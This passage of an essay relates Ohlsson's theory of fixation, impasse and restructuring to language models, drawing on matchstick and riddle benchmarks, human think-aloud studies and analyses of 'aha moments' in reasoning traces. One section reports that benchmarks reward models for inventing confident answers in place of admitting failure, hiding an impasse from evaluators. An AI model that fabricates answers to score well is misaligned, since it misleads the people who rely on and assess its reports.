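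Such guesses are sometimes sensible, since a person who misquotes a famous puzzle probably wants the famous answer. Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar defence of the models in their study, that expecting a trick is rational if nearly every riddle in the training text has one. They reply that the models still failed to check whether the given riddle needed a trick.

Ohlsson's theory suggests a further reply, because the constraints that block people are sensible too. Most locked doors need a key, and the numbers in a school exercise are usually the part to work on. An assumption can be right in most cases and still keep a solver from finding the answer in a particular case, so a reasonable guess can still reflect fixation. It matters more whether the model treated the literal version as a real possibility. If the model points out the odd wording and answers both versions, the assumption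 has not limited its options.

Nothing in the puzzles about making 24 looks like a mistake, so a suspected typing error cannot explain why Gemini 3 Flash overlooked factorials.

### Matchsticks with a fixed equals sign

Matchstick arithmetic offers a more direct comparison with the human experiments. *MathSticks* (Ji, Tan and colleagues, 2025) replaces Roman numerals with the digits of a calculator display, each made of up to seven sticks. The solver has to correct a false addition or subtraction by moving one or two sticks. The test set has 400 puzzles, divided equally among four levels that depend on how many of the numbers have two digits. The models attempted each puzzle twice, once with only a picture and once with the equation also written as text.

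| Solver | With text: all puzzles | With text: operator changes | With text: operator stays | Image only: all puzzles | Image only: operator changes | Image only: operator stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 60.0% | 51.5% | 65.2% | 38.5% | 34.2% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.3% | 38.9% | 49.1% | 22.5% | 19.7% | 25.1% |
| o4-mini | 24.8% | 21.2% | 27.0% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.3% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

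Three people, working from the picture alone, averaged 91.7% and took a little over a minute per puzzle.

Weak perception explains part of the gap. o3 lost more than 20 points when it had to read the equation from the picture, and models confused digits such as 5 and 6. Some models also made errors unrelated to perception or fixation, such as moving a stick from an empty position or stopping at an equation that was still false.

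The puzzles that require a different operator bear more directly on the theory. A solver who takes the upright stick out of a plus sign has to add it to one of the digits, because it can't go anywhere else. Each such solution therefore changes a number as well as the operator, as in the Type B problems of Knoblich and colleagues. People found Type B harder than Type A, where only the numbers change, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also less accurate when the operator had to change. In the table, two weaker models scored slightly higher when the operator had to change, but their scores are too low for the difference to mean much.

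Ji and colleagues infer that models are biased towards changing digits. Such a bias would be a constraint in Ohlsson's sense, but their results do not isolate it from other causes. The two groups of puzzles may also differ in how many sticks the solver has to move, and that number had a larger effect. When given the text, o3 solved 82.5% of the puzzles that could be solved only by moving one stick and 52.9% of those that needed two. Many puzzles also have several solutions, and only some of these may change the operator.

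MathSticks has no counterpart to Type C problems, whose solutions have a second equals sign. The theory predicts that constraints cause the most difficulty in these problems. In MathSticks, the horizontal bar of the plus sign is fixed and the equals sign is a separator whose sticks cannot move, so a model could score 100% without relaxing the constraint that an equation must set out a calculation.

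A newer task in *VisGym* (2026) gives the equals sign a position number like any other symbol. But the task accepts an answer if the left side of the equation equals the right side, which leaves no obvious place for a second equals sign.

The puzzles are also well suited to search. The largest have 43 stick positions, including one in the operator, so there are only a few hundred ways to move a single stick. The prompt explains that every position has a label, so a solver that works through the labels will reach the operator without questioning any assumptions. People looking at an ordinary matchstick equation don't have a list of labels to work through.

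o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from the spring of 2025, so their scores are a poor estimate of what current models could do. A higher score from a newer model would still not show that it had relaxed a constraint, because the equals sign would be just as fixed and the list of positions just as short.

### What counts as a chunk for a model

Chunks raise a separate difficulty because a model may not group the parts of a problem as a person does. Before a model processes a text, software divides it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The model receives a number for each token, not the letters inside it. A word that forms a single token is therefore closer to a tight chunk for a model, while a fluent reader treats a word as a loose chunk because its letters are visible and familiar.

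Models can still learn spellings, because people spell words out in the training text. In *CUTE* (2024), Lukas Edman, Helmut Schmid and Alexander Fraser found that most of the models they tested could spell their tokens but often could not use the spelling to insert, delete or swap letters. This resembles Ohlsson's unwarranted impasse, in which the solver has the relevant knowledge but does not apply it.

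Other failures may reflect missing knowledge. For *The Strawberry Problem* (2025), Adrian Cosma and colleagues trained models under controlled conditions and found that the ability to handle letters appeared suddenly and late in training. The title refers to models that miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". A model that fails a letter puzzle may therefore need more training rather than a new representation.

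These differences matter when giving a model the original matchstick puzzles. People find Type D hard because they have to see the X as two slanted sticks. If the equation is typed, the model receives a token for the letter X and has to remember what the letter looks like. If the equation is a picture, the software usually divides it into square patches whose edges do not follow the sticks. A labelled diagram, by contrast, already separates a digit into its parts. The order of difficulty that Knoblich and colleagues found in people may therefore not hold for a model, even if the model also has trouble breaking up chunks.

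Japanese children's riddles provide a test with a different writing system. Many are puns, such as the familiar one that asks which *pan* (bread) nobody can eat. The answer is *furaipan*, a frying pan. Others require the solver to take a written character apart. The character for "bright", 明, for example, combines those for "sun" and "moon". A Japanese reader can see both parts, but the character's token does not show them.

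In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) chose such riddles because they require constraint relaxation and chunk decomposition. They tested 38 models from 2023 to 2025, without web access, on 201 riddles. For 120 of these, they also had answers from 126 people, who attempted 20 riddles each. On this subset, people averaged 52.9%, models trained for reasoning averaged 17.6%, and other models averaged 7.6%. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, scored within the margin of error for the human average (46.6% to 59.2%).

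Few participants scored near that average, because scores clustered at 0 and 20 out of 20. The researchers link this pattern to insight, but it would also appear if some participants remembered the riddles from childhood, when most Japanese people encounter them.

The low scores of most models are evidence that they did not simply recall the answers, but the scores do not show why the models failed. Puns depend on how words sound, which Japanese characters often do not show, so some models may have lacked the knowledge to solve them. Mizumoto and colleagues also searched the reasoning traces of four models and found the correct answer in 5% to 39% of the cases where the final answer was wrong. They counted any literal match, so some of these may be accidental. In the rest, the model had already thought of the answer, so its representation of the riddle did not exclude it, and it failed because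 it did not recognise the answer as correct.

Puzzles that depend on how the text looks are still hard for the newest models. Several of the 17 puzzles that no model solved in *Puzzling-Bench* involve ciphers, cryptic clues or messages hidden in the text. *Puzzling-Bench* describes plain riddles as "the solved genre" and puzzles that hide information in their presentation as unsolved. To solve the latter, a person may have to stop reading the words and look at their first letters or their layout. This is a form of chunk decomposition, which tokens would make harder for a model. But many of the unsolved puzzles also involve mathematics, and the benchmark did not test whether spacing out the letters would make a puzzle easier.

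### First attempts in research work

Fixation would be harder to identify in a longer task with no single correct answer. For example, a model working on a research question might adapt an existing idea, stick to its first attempt and never try a better approach.

One would expect this from a solver whose first representation limits what it considers, but also from a solver that could think of alternatives but stops as soon as it has something acceptable. Telling the model to discard its first attempt might help to distinguish the two. If it then produces a different approach, it had probably stopped too early. If it produces variations on the same approach, fixation is more likely, although the model may also lack the knowledge for anything else.

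## Whether restructuring needs an impasse

People who keep to a failing approach eventually run out of things to try and stop, but a language model in the same position usually goes on writing. One could argue from this difference that models never restructure. Restructuring follows an impasse, and a solver at an impasse visibly stops and does not know what to do next, which models never do. Their successes would then have to come from recall or search.

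Every step of the argument is doubtful. Some people seem to change their representation without getting stuck, observers often cannot tell who is stuck, and not everything that makes a person stop applies to a model. If the argument did work, no result could count as restructuring, so an evaluator would not need altered puzzles or checks on the training data.

*The dynamics of search, impasse, and representational change provide a coherent explanation* (Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich, 2014) presents the version of Ohlsson's theory that ties restructuring most closely to impasse. In this model, a solver whose first representation contains the solution may never get stuck. Otherwise the search ends in an impasse, which may lead to a new representation and a second search. Solvers form a new representation only after an impasse.

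### How often people get stuck

Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg tested this sequence by asking people to think aloud. Weisberg argues that insight relies on the same conscious, step-by-step thinking as other problem solving. On this view, information from a failed attempt can change the representation directly. For example, someone who tries to pin a candle to the wall may notice how heavy the candle is and start looking for a sturdier support.

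In a 2013 study, Fleck and Weisberg gave people five insight problems and classified how each solver reached the answer. Some applied a solution they knew from a similar problem, some used rules of thumb to narrow the search, and others restructured the problem after several failures. *Insight, interactivity and materiality* (Vallée-Tourangeau, 2014) reproduces the record of one participant who had to plant ten trees in five rows of four, which is the ten-penny problem with different objects. The participant laid out two rows of five, said the task didn't sound possible, and tried diagonals. They then noticed that each tree had to belong to more than one row, made a triangle, and drew a star. Fleck and Weisberg classed this as restructuring in response to unsuccessful work, without an impasse.

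Vallée-Tourangeau doubts that such a record can show what came first, because the participant was moving model trees around while talking and may have got the new idea from seeing an arrangement on the table. He calculates from their data that 67% of participants restructured when they had objects to handle, compared with 18% when they did not. This makes the cause of the change less clear, but the participant still found the star without appearing to run out of ideas.

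Thinking aloud might also interfere with the process under study. In 1993, Jonathan Schooler, Ohlsson and Kevin Brooks found that it made people worse at insight problems but not at other problems. Fleck and Weisberg therefore compared their participants with a group who worked silently, and Macchi (2025) reports that the two groups solved equally many problems. This makes a large distortion less likely, though the groups may still have reached their answers in different ways.

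Other researchers have identified impasses in different ways. In *Insight problem solving is not that special, but business is not quite 'as usual'*, Salmon-Mordekovich and Leikin (2023) explained to 115 students what an impasse was and asked them to press a button whenever they reached one. After each problem, the students said whether the answer had come as an insight. In *Support for Gestalt Versus Business-As-Usual Theories of Insight Depends on Operational Definition*, Lee (2015) filmed 89 students thinking aloud over six puzzles. Raters then looked for silence, stillness, frustration, mindless rereading of the instructions or remarks such as "I'm lost".

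Fedor, Szathmáry and Öllinger (2015), in *Problem solving stages in the five square problem*, used only people's moves to identify search and impasse. Their puzzle is a cross of five matchstick squares, and the solver has to move three sticks to leave four squares of equal size. Most people assume the shape must stay in one piece, so they put sticks next to the cross. The researchers analysed 101 people who worked on the puzzle online for up to 15 minutes, and recorded every grid position each person used. They counted three or more moves in a row, each to a new position, as search. They counted three or more in a row with no new position, or an unusually long pause, as an impasse.

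The four studies give very different answers.

| Study | What counted as an impasse | How often a solution followed one |
|---|---|---|
| Fleck and Weisberg (2013) | Signs in the think-aloud record | 7% of insight solutions |
| Salmon-Mordekovich and Leikin | The solver pressed a button | 8% of solutions reported as insights |
| Lee | Raters saw signs of it on video | 62% of correct solutions |
| Fedor and colleagues | Repeated positions or a long pause | 79% of people who solved the puzzle |

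Part of the gap comes from which solutions the researchers counted. Of the solutions that Lee's students described as sudden, 44% followed an impasse. Lee's puzzles were also harder. Students solved 24% of them, compared with about half in the button study. Students in the button study had to count aloud or tap a pattern during two-thirds of the problems, so they may have forgotten to press the button. Fedor and colleagues used a generous criterion, since almost anyone who makes enough moves will sometimes pause for much longer than usual.

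*Current Understanding of the "Insight" Phenomenon Across Disciplines* also notes that impasses are more common on classic puzzles such as the candle problem, which mislead people, than on word puzzles. *The Penny Drops* (Friedlander and Fine, 2018) describes a study of skilled anagram solvers in which 47% of solutions came to mind at once and another 27% came suddenly after fruitless attempts. In a study of word-association puzzles, 171 of 218 insight solutions were almost immediate, taking about seven seconds on average.

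No plausible correction would bring all of these figures to 100%. Even by the most generous measure, eight of the 39 people who solved the five-square puzzle did so without an impasse.

### How defenders of the theory reply

Someone who solves a puzzle without reaching an impasse may have represented it suitably from the start, and so may not have restructured it at all. Ash, Jee and Wiley (2012) tested this possibility in *Investigating Insight as Sudden Learning*. Before people began a puzzle, they rated how important each part of it would be to the solution. In the eight-coin problem, for example, only two of the coins are the right ones to move, so a person who rates those two highly has a good initial representation. According to Lee, people who solved a puzzle without an impasse had given better ratings on average than those who got stuck first. This difference did not appear with ordinary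 arithmetic problems.

This is good evidence that some people avoid an impasse because they start well. But a difference in averages doesn't rule out that others started badly and changed their approach without getting stuck, as the participant with the trees appears to have done.

Another reply is that an impasse can be too slight to notice. Hans Stuyck and co-authors asked 42 people to solve 70 word puzzles and report whether they had experienced an impasse or restructuring on each. *The irreconcilability of insight* summarises their view that a full impasse accompanies insight less often than psychologists had thought, but that some "more subtle form of impasse" may still come first. One candidate is an early sense that two parts of the problem conflict.

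This reply protects the claim that restructuring needs an impasse but undermines the argument about models. If an impasse can be brief and show no outward sign, then failing to observe one in a model doesn't show that none occurred.

Ohlsson wrote in his 2011 book that "representational change processes do not correspond to any particular overt behaviors". His theory is about how a solver represents a problem, and visible stopping is only a sign of that. Öllinger and colleagues likewise treat restructuring, not impasse, as what distinguishes insight from other problem solving. A defender of the theory can therefore accept that some people restructure before they get stuck. The theory would lose part of its explanation of what triggers restructuring, but it could keep its predictions about which assumptions are hard to drop.

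A solver can also hold a bad representation without ever reaching an impasse. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* found that its 168 participants benefited from hints about search and representation only when they had both. It concludes that the initial set of options can be so large that people never run out, so they fail while still searching. Ivan Ash and Jennifer Wiley had shown in 2006 that the number of initial moves matters, using pairs of puzzles that needed the same restructuring. One puzzle in each pair offered so few initial moves that people exhausted them almost at once, and the other offered many. People with better working memory solved more of the puzzles with many moves, but had no advantage on the others. Ash and Wiley inferred that working memory helps with the search before an impasse rather than with the restructuring.

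A model that can write thousands of words about one puzzle may be like the people who never ran out of moves. It can explore the wrong options at length, so an evaluator who waits for it to stop will miss the fixation.

### Whether an observer can recognise an impasse

The five-square study also tested whether people's behaviour matches their feeling of being stuck. Some participants had a button marked "I'm stuck". Of those who failed the puzzle, 79% pressed it at least once, compared with 33% of those who solved it. Pressing the button was therefore somewhat related to difficulty, but people pressed it about as often while exploring new positions as while repeating old ones or doing nothing.

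Two standard ways of identifying an impasse gave different results about when the same people were at one. Fedor and colleagues suggest that people may not know when they are at an impasse, that they may not have understood the instructions, or that repetition and inactivity may be poor signs of an impasse.

The order of events also varied more than the theory suggests. Only 11 of the 39 successful solvers searched, got stuck and then either searched again or went straight to the solution. Another 20 alternated between search and impasse several times. Fedor and colleagues therefore propose a looser model in which searching, repeating and doing nothing can follow each other in any order before and after restructuring. It also allows a solver to begin with the wider set of options.

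In the second half of their moves, people used the positions next to the cross less often, and used the positions that could form part of the solution about twice as often as before. This change is a more useful clue than the pauses because it is closer to what Ohlsson means by restructuring, and an observer can measure it without deciding whether anyone was stuck.

The feeling of insight is no better a sign of restructuring. In *Solving Classical Insight Problems Without Aha! Experience*, Danek, Wiley and Öllinger (2016) studied the nine-dot problem, the eight-coin problem and matchstick arithmetic. They expected fewer "aha" experiences on puzzles with several constraints to relax, because solvers would drop the constraints one at a time and the answer would not seem sudden. The results supported this, and many people solved the puzzles with no such experience. In Lee's study, 78% of solutions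 without an impasse felt sudden, compared with 38% of those that followed one. An "Aha!" in a model's reasoning trace is therefore weak evidence of restructuring, even setting aside the possibility that the model learned to write it from people.

### Why a model keeps going

A language model cannot fall silent the way a person can. The probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens always add up to one, so there is always a token to pick, however little progress the model is making. The text ends only when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Each token also takes roughly the same amount of computation, so the model has no direct counterpart to a person's pause before a difficult step.

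Nasvytis and Fan found that people thinking aloud talked for a larger share of the time on matchstick problems they solved than on problems they failed, and talked more on the first problem they solved than on those before it. An observer can therefore learn something about a person's progress from their silence. The length of a model's trace cannot be used this way, since a model may write at length because it is lost or because the problem has many steps.

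A model also doesn't have to settle on a single reading of a problem. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller examined how small models process sentences that initially mislead readers. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", for example, the man at first seems to be hunting the deer. Most of the models' active features corresponded to one reading, but some corresponded to the other, so the models gave weight to both at once.

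This result comes from sentences and may not extend to insight problems, but it does show how a model could move to a new reading without an impasse. In Ohlsson's 2011 account, there is also a weaker interpretation below the dominant one, but it takes over only after failures have weakened the dominant one. In a model, sampling can produce a less likely reading at any point, including the start.

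Failure may even have the opposite effect on a model from the one Ohlsson describes. A trained model's network does not change while it works on a problem, but everything it has written stays in its context, the text it uses to produce the next token. A failed attempt in the context can make similar text more likely. Akshit Sinha and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They had models look up numbers and keep a running total over many easy steps, and planted errors in the record of earlier steps. The models made more new errors when the record contained more errors, and this was true of larger models too. Models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided the effect.

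In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Philippe Laban and colleagues (2025) gave models the details of a task over several messages instead of all at once, and performance fell by 39% on average. The models often guessed at the missing details, attempted an answer too early and then relied on it too heavily.

The context can also help, because a model that writes down that an approach failed and why can use that information in its next attempt, much as Weisberg thinks people do. But repeating a failed approach won't necessarily make the model less likely to try it again. In Ohlsson's theory, an impasse is useful because that likelihood gradually falls with each failure.

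### One run and a hundred runs

An evaluator can also erase a model's failures by running the same prompt again, since the new run contains no trace of earlier attempts. This makes it unclear what is supposed to be stuck.

Suppose that a model solves a certain puzzle in 2% of its attempts. If p is the chance of success in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.02, this passes one half after 35 attempts and reaches about 87% after 100. A system that runs the model 100 times will therefore usually produce a solution, even though 98 of the runs fail on average and a reader who looked at one of them would probably see a model making no progress.

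A person cannot start afresh like this, because they remember having failed. A hundred fresh runs are more like a hundred people who each try the puzzle once. If two or three solve it, we would not say that the group had overcome an impasse. Those two or three may have started with a different representation of the puzzle. The same may be true of the successful runs, so the 87% is evidence of what the system can produce, not of whether any run restructured the problem.

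The calculation assumes that the 2% applies to this particular puzzle. If it is an average over many puzzles, the result can be quite different. For example, a model that always solves one puzzle in 50 and never solves the others also averages 2%, but after 100 attempts at each puzzle it would still have solved only 2% of them. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the chance of continued failure on any one problem shrinks exponentially with more attempts, as in the formula, but that progress across a whole benchmark is much slower because some problems have extremely low success rates.

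The system must also recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024) had a model try to fix faults in real software, using automatic tests to check each attempt. It fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250. On tasks without such tests, the usual methods of choosing among the answers stopped improving long before the model stopped producing new correct ones. A solution to a matchstick equation is easy to check, but a correct answer to an open research question may go unnoticed among the failures.

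An evaluator has to say whether a claim that a model is stuck refers to a single run, a conversation with several attempts or a system that starts many runs. Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich's sequence of stages describes one solver who remembers earlier attempts, so the closest match is a single run or conversation. If the system passes notes between runs, as OpenAI's did when its agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, even a new run may start with the results of earlier failures.

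### Possible substitutes for an impasse

Some model behaviour resembles parts of an impasse. The closest match is repetition, which Fedor and colleagues counted as a sign of impasse in people. Charilaos Pipis and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, studied models that keep repeating the same text instead of finishing a problem. Looping was common at low temperature, a setting that makes the most likely tokens even more likely to be chosen. Larger models looped less, but smaller models trained on a larger model's output looped often, even when the larger one rarely did.

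Pipis and colleagues traced some loops to steps that are hard to learn. If a model has not learned the step that makes progress but has learned an easy one that leads back to where it was, it tends to take the easy one. The model is stuck, but for a different reason than the solver in Ohlsson's theory, who has the needed knowledge but represents the problem in a way that keeps it inactive. Raising the temperature reduced looping without correcting the underlying errors. No such adjustment can free a person from an impasse, and a model that stops looping after one has not necessarily changed its representation.

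A model can also repeat an approach without repeating its words, as Ye's agents did when they kept calling scheduling tools that had stopped working reliably. These agents persisted after failure, whereas a person at an impasse has stopped because no alternative comes to mind.

Uncertainty over the next token might seem closer to not knowing what to do. Researchers measure it as entropy, which is low when one token is almost certain and high when many are about equally likely. The entropy is 1 bit if two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and about 0.08 bits if one has 99% and the other 1%. Shenzhi Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that most tokens in reasoning traces have low entropy. The few with high entropy tend to occur where the reasoning can go in different directions, often at words such as "however" or "suppose". When the researchers trained models using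 only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, the models did about as well as with ordinary training, and larger ones did better.

These forks matter to how models reason, but a fork is nearly the opposite of an impasse. At a fork, the model has several plausible ways to continue, whereas a person at an impasse cannot think of one. A fixated model might show low entropy, because it assigns high probability to the wrong approach. Entropy also rises when a model could say the same thing in two ways. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues addressed this by sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning, so that only differences in meaning counted as uncertainty. This makes the measure better at detecting unreliable answers, but a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will still score low on uncertainty.

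Some models have the opposite problem and drop ideas too quickly. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025), Yue Wang and colleagues studied models that reason at length on difficult mathematics problems. Wrong answers contained far more switches between lines of thought than correct ones, and most wrong answers included at least one early line that other models judged promising. The researchers then made words that introduce a switch, such as "alternatively", less likely for a while after each new line began. This raised accuracy without further training.

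A person at an impasse has stayed too long with an unworkable approach, whereas the model in this study had often found a workable one and needed to stay with it. The two may look alike when a run is full of abandoned ideas, but they need different help. Counting switches cannot separate them, because a switch may lead to a new representation, to another move within the old one, or back to something the model has already tried.

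The remaining candidate for an impasse is giving up. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models increasingly large puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. At first the models wrote more as the puzzles grew. Near the size at which they began to fail completely, they wrote less, although they were well below their output limit.

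Critics soon offered more ordinary explanations for this behavior, which resembles a solver losing hope. A Tower of Hanoi with n discs needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs need at least 1,023, and the models had to write out every move. Some of their answers included a statement that not every move would be listed. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution, so more effort could not have helped. The Tower of Hanoi is also a poor test of Ohlsson's theory, because a solver who knows the standard method can solve it with patience and doesn't need a new representation.

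Many models invent an answer when they should give up. Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* how tests encourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Training that rewards high scores will therefore favour guessing. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on questions, many of which had no answer, and found that extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer.

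An invented answer can hide an impasse from an evaluator. A student who is stuck on a matchstick problem can sit quietly until time runs out, and the experimenter records a long pause and a failure. A model with the same difficulty may write a confident solution that breaks the rules. Similarly, models given the riddles that Fascendini and colleagues altered supplied a trick where none was needed. An evaluator can reduce the pressure to guess by giving partial credit for "I have not found a solution". But a model that then declines to answer may still lack the necessary knowledge, in which case restructuring could not resolve its failure.

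## Changes of approach in reasoning traces and inside the network

The first half of Ohlsson's theory concerns fixation. In the second half, the solver's representation of the problem changes, and the new representation leads to the solution. The best-known claim that a language model has done something similar comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 reported an "aha moment" in its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

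### The "aha moment" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek started with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and trained it further by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model attempts many problems, and software adjusts the network to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and the right format, without first training the model on worked examples of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts that the model's answers became longer and more accurate during training. The model also began to reconsider what it had written, often after words such as "wait" or "alternatively".

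DeepSeek published an excerpt from a reasoning trace in which a model was asked for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squared both sides twice and got an equation containing x⁴. It then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. The excerpt ends soon afterwards, with the model squaring both sides as before. It shows the model starting over, but it does not show a new representation of the problem.

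After two squarings, the equation is x⁴ − 2ax² − x + a² − a = 0, which is hard to solve for x. Most people would treat x as the unknown, because the question asks about x. But the equation is quadratic in a, so a solver can treat a as the unknown and rewrite it as a² − (2x² + 1)a + x⁴ − x = 0. Its solutions are a = x² + x + 1 and a = x² − x. Only the first is compatible with the original equation, and it gives x = (−1 + √(4a − 3))/2. The assumption that x must be the unknown is a constraint in Ohlsson's sense, and dropping it gives a new representation in which the problem is easy. An evaluator should look for a step like this rather than for the word "wait".

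Other researchers soon questioned whether reinforcement learning had produced the behaviour. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, already wrote "Aha" and "wait" in some of its answers to 500 mathematics questions. R1-Zero reflected on its work more often, but this did not necessarily make its answers more accurate. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes attempts to reproduce the training. In one, the model reflected on its work from the start, and in another it learned to correct itself without exclamations.

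DeepSeek-R1, the better-known model that followed, is an even weaker case because it could have learned to write "wait" from examples it was given. R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. They examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from base models that hardly used the word. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 still wrote "wait" less than once in 20,000 tokens. In the OLMo-3 model, the word became about 100 times more common during a middle stage of training that included reasoning traces. Models therefore usually pick up "wait" from text, and they can become much better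 at mathematics while hardly using it.

The word "wait" is still informative in some models. Kou and colleagues planted an arithmetic error in a partial solution and let a version of OLMo-3 continue. The model wrote "wait" within two sentences 74% of the time, compared with 25% when the partial solution was correct. This suggests that the model often detects the error, but correcting arithmetic doesn't require a new representation.

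### A million traces

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested on a large scale whether changes of approach help. They trained three small models by reinforcement learning and saved copies, called checkpoints, along the way. The main one was a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The others were a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each checkpoint attempted every test problem eight times at each of four temperatures, which produced more than a million reasoning traces.

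All three models worked on mathematics. Only the smallest also worked on Rush Hour, a sliding-block game like the one in which Jones's students had to move a taxi, and on cryptic crosswords, in which the obvious reading of a clue is misleading. For example, "Shoe liner at home on fish" gives INSOLE, because "at home" means IN and the fish is a SOLE.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro counted a trace as containing a shift if the model signalled that it was reconsidering and then materially changed its plan. They reserved the term "aha moment" for something stricter, with three conditions:

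- **Earlier failure:** All earlier checkpoints nearly always failed the problem.
- **Earlier stability:** Those checkpoints rarely shifted while working on it.
- **Gain in accuracy:** At the current checkpoint, traces with a shift are correct more often than traces overall.

The usual threshold for the first two conditions was one in eight. With eight attempts per problem, a single earlier success or shift ruled out an aha moment.

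This definition of an aha moment differs from Ohlsson's idea of insight because the earlier failures belong to earlier checkpoints of the model, and nothing from those attempts is in the trace where the shift occurs. If an earlier checkpoint had once solved the problem, a model that fails for two pages and then restructures it would not count as having an aha moment.

Shifts occurred in 6.31% of all traces, and events that met the strict definition were even rarer. For the smallest model, 2.57% of traces with a shift were correct, compared with 16.44% of those without. Shifts did not become helpful later in training. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable behaviour rather than a way for models to correct themselves.

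The gap between 2.57% and 16.44% is much less striking when the three tasks are separated.

| Task (smallest model) | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model almost never solved a Rush Hour puzzle, with or without a shift, and these puzzles make up about 83% of the traces with a shift but only 41% of those without one. Most of the overall gap in accuracy therefore comes from the mix of tasks. Excluding Rush Hour, accuracy is about 15% with a shift and 28% without.

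The mathematics results are better evidence that shifts don't help, but they have the same problem on a smaller scale, because harder questions may prompt more shifts. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared attempts at the same question, the gap fell from about 18 percentage points to 8. Even the remaining gap may not be caused by shifting, because a model has more reason to reconsider an attempt that has already gone wrong. Ohlsson's theory would also predict more restructuring in attempts that are going badly. A fairer comparison would continue the same failing attempt many times and compare the continuations that shift with those that don't.

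The results conflict for the crosswords, which are the closest tasks to insight problems. In the table, the model was twice as accurate after a shift, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for clue difficulty. Another analysis of the same number of traces put accuracy about 6 points lower after a shift. For DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers tested for comparison, the paper reports a shift rate of at most 0.25% in the text but 4.96% in a table, so neither figure is safe to rely on.

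The method for detecting shifts could also miss changes of approach that weren't marked by certain phrases. Software first searched each trace for phrases such as "wait" or "I was wrong", and GPT-4o then judged whether the plan had really changed. This may not have mattered much for visible changes, since people found no shifts in 100 mathematics traces without any of the phrases. GPT-4o also agreed with the majority of human raters on 18 of 20 test examples. But automatic judges can get the direction of a trend wrong. In a separate check by Kou and colleagues, human labels showed revisions rising over training from 1.3% to 15.9% of sentences, while one model's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9% and a second model agreed with the human raters.

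Many of the shifts would not be restructuring in any case. The instructions for human raters include the example of a solver who starts to solve a quadratic equation by completing the square, finds this awkward and factors it instead. Both are standard methods, so a student who knows both is searching among familiar options. Some shifts were also not spontaneous. The crossword prompt included an instruction to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever an answer failed a check, and a worked example of a solver doing so.

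The mathematics prompt also limited answers to 750 tokens, or roughly two pages, which left the models little room to fail and start again. Training raised the smallest model's mathematics score only from 31% to 35%, so these models may have learned little about when to change approach. The results are a poor guide to what much larger models do with much longer traces.

### Telling a model to reconsider

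d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also tested what happens when the prompt asks for a shift. After a first attempt, they ran the model again with an added sentence telling it to reconsider and think step by step. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 50,600 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong. Crosswords improved by less than half a percentage point, with almost as many answers getting worse as better.

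A second attempt with the original prompt would be no more accurate on average, so the added text probably helped. It may have made the model check its work more carefully rather than change its approach. The other wordings the researchers tried also asked for reconsideration, so they don't show which of these happened. The small effect on crosswords, where a solver often needs a new reading of the clue, fits the idea that the model mainly checked its work.

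The sentence is also less specific than the hint, used in the matchstick experiments, that operators can change. The solver is asked to drop something but not told what. A model that succeeds after such a prompt had help deciding when to reconsider, but it still had to find the new approach itself.

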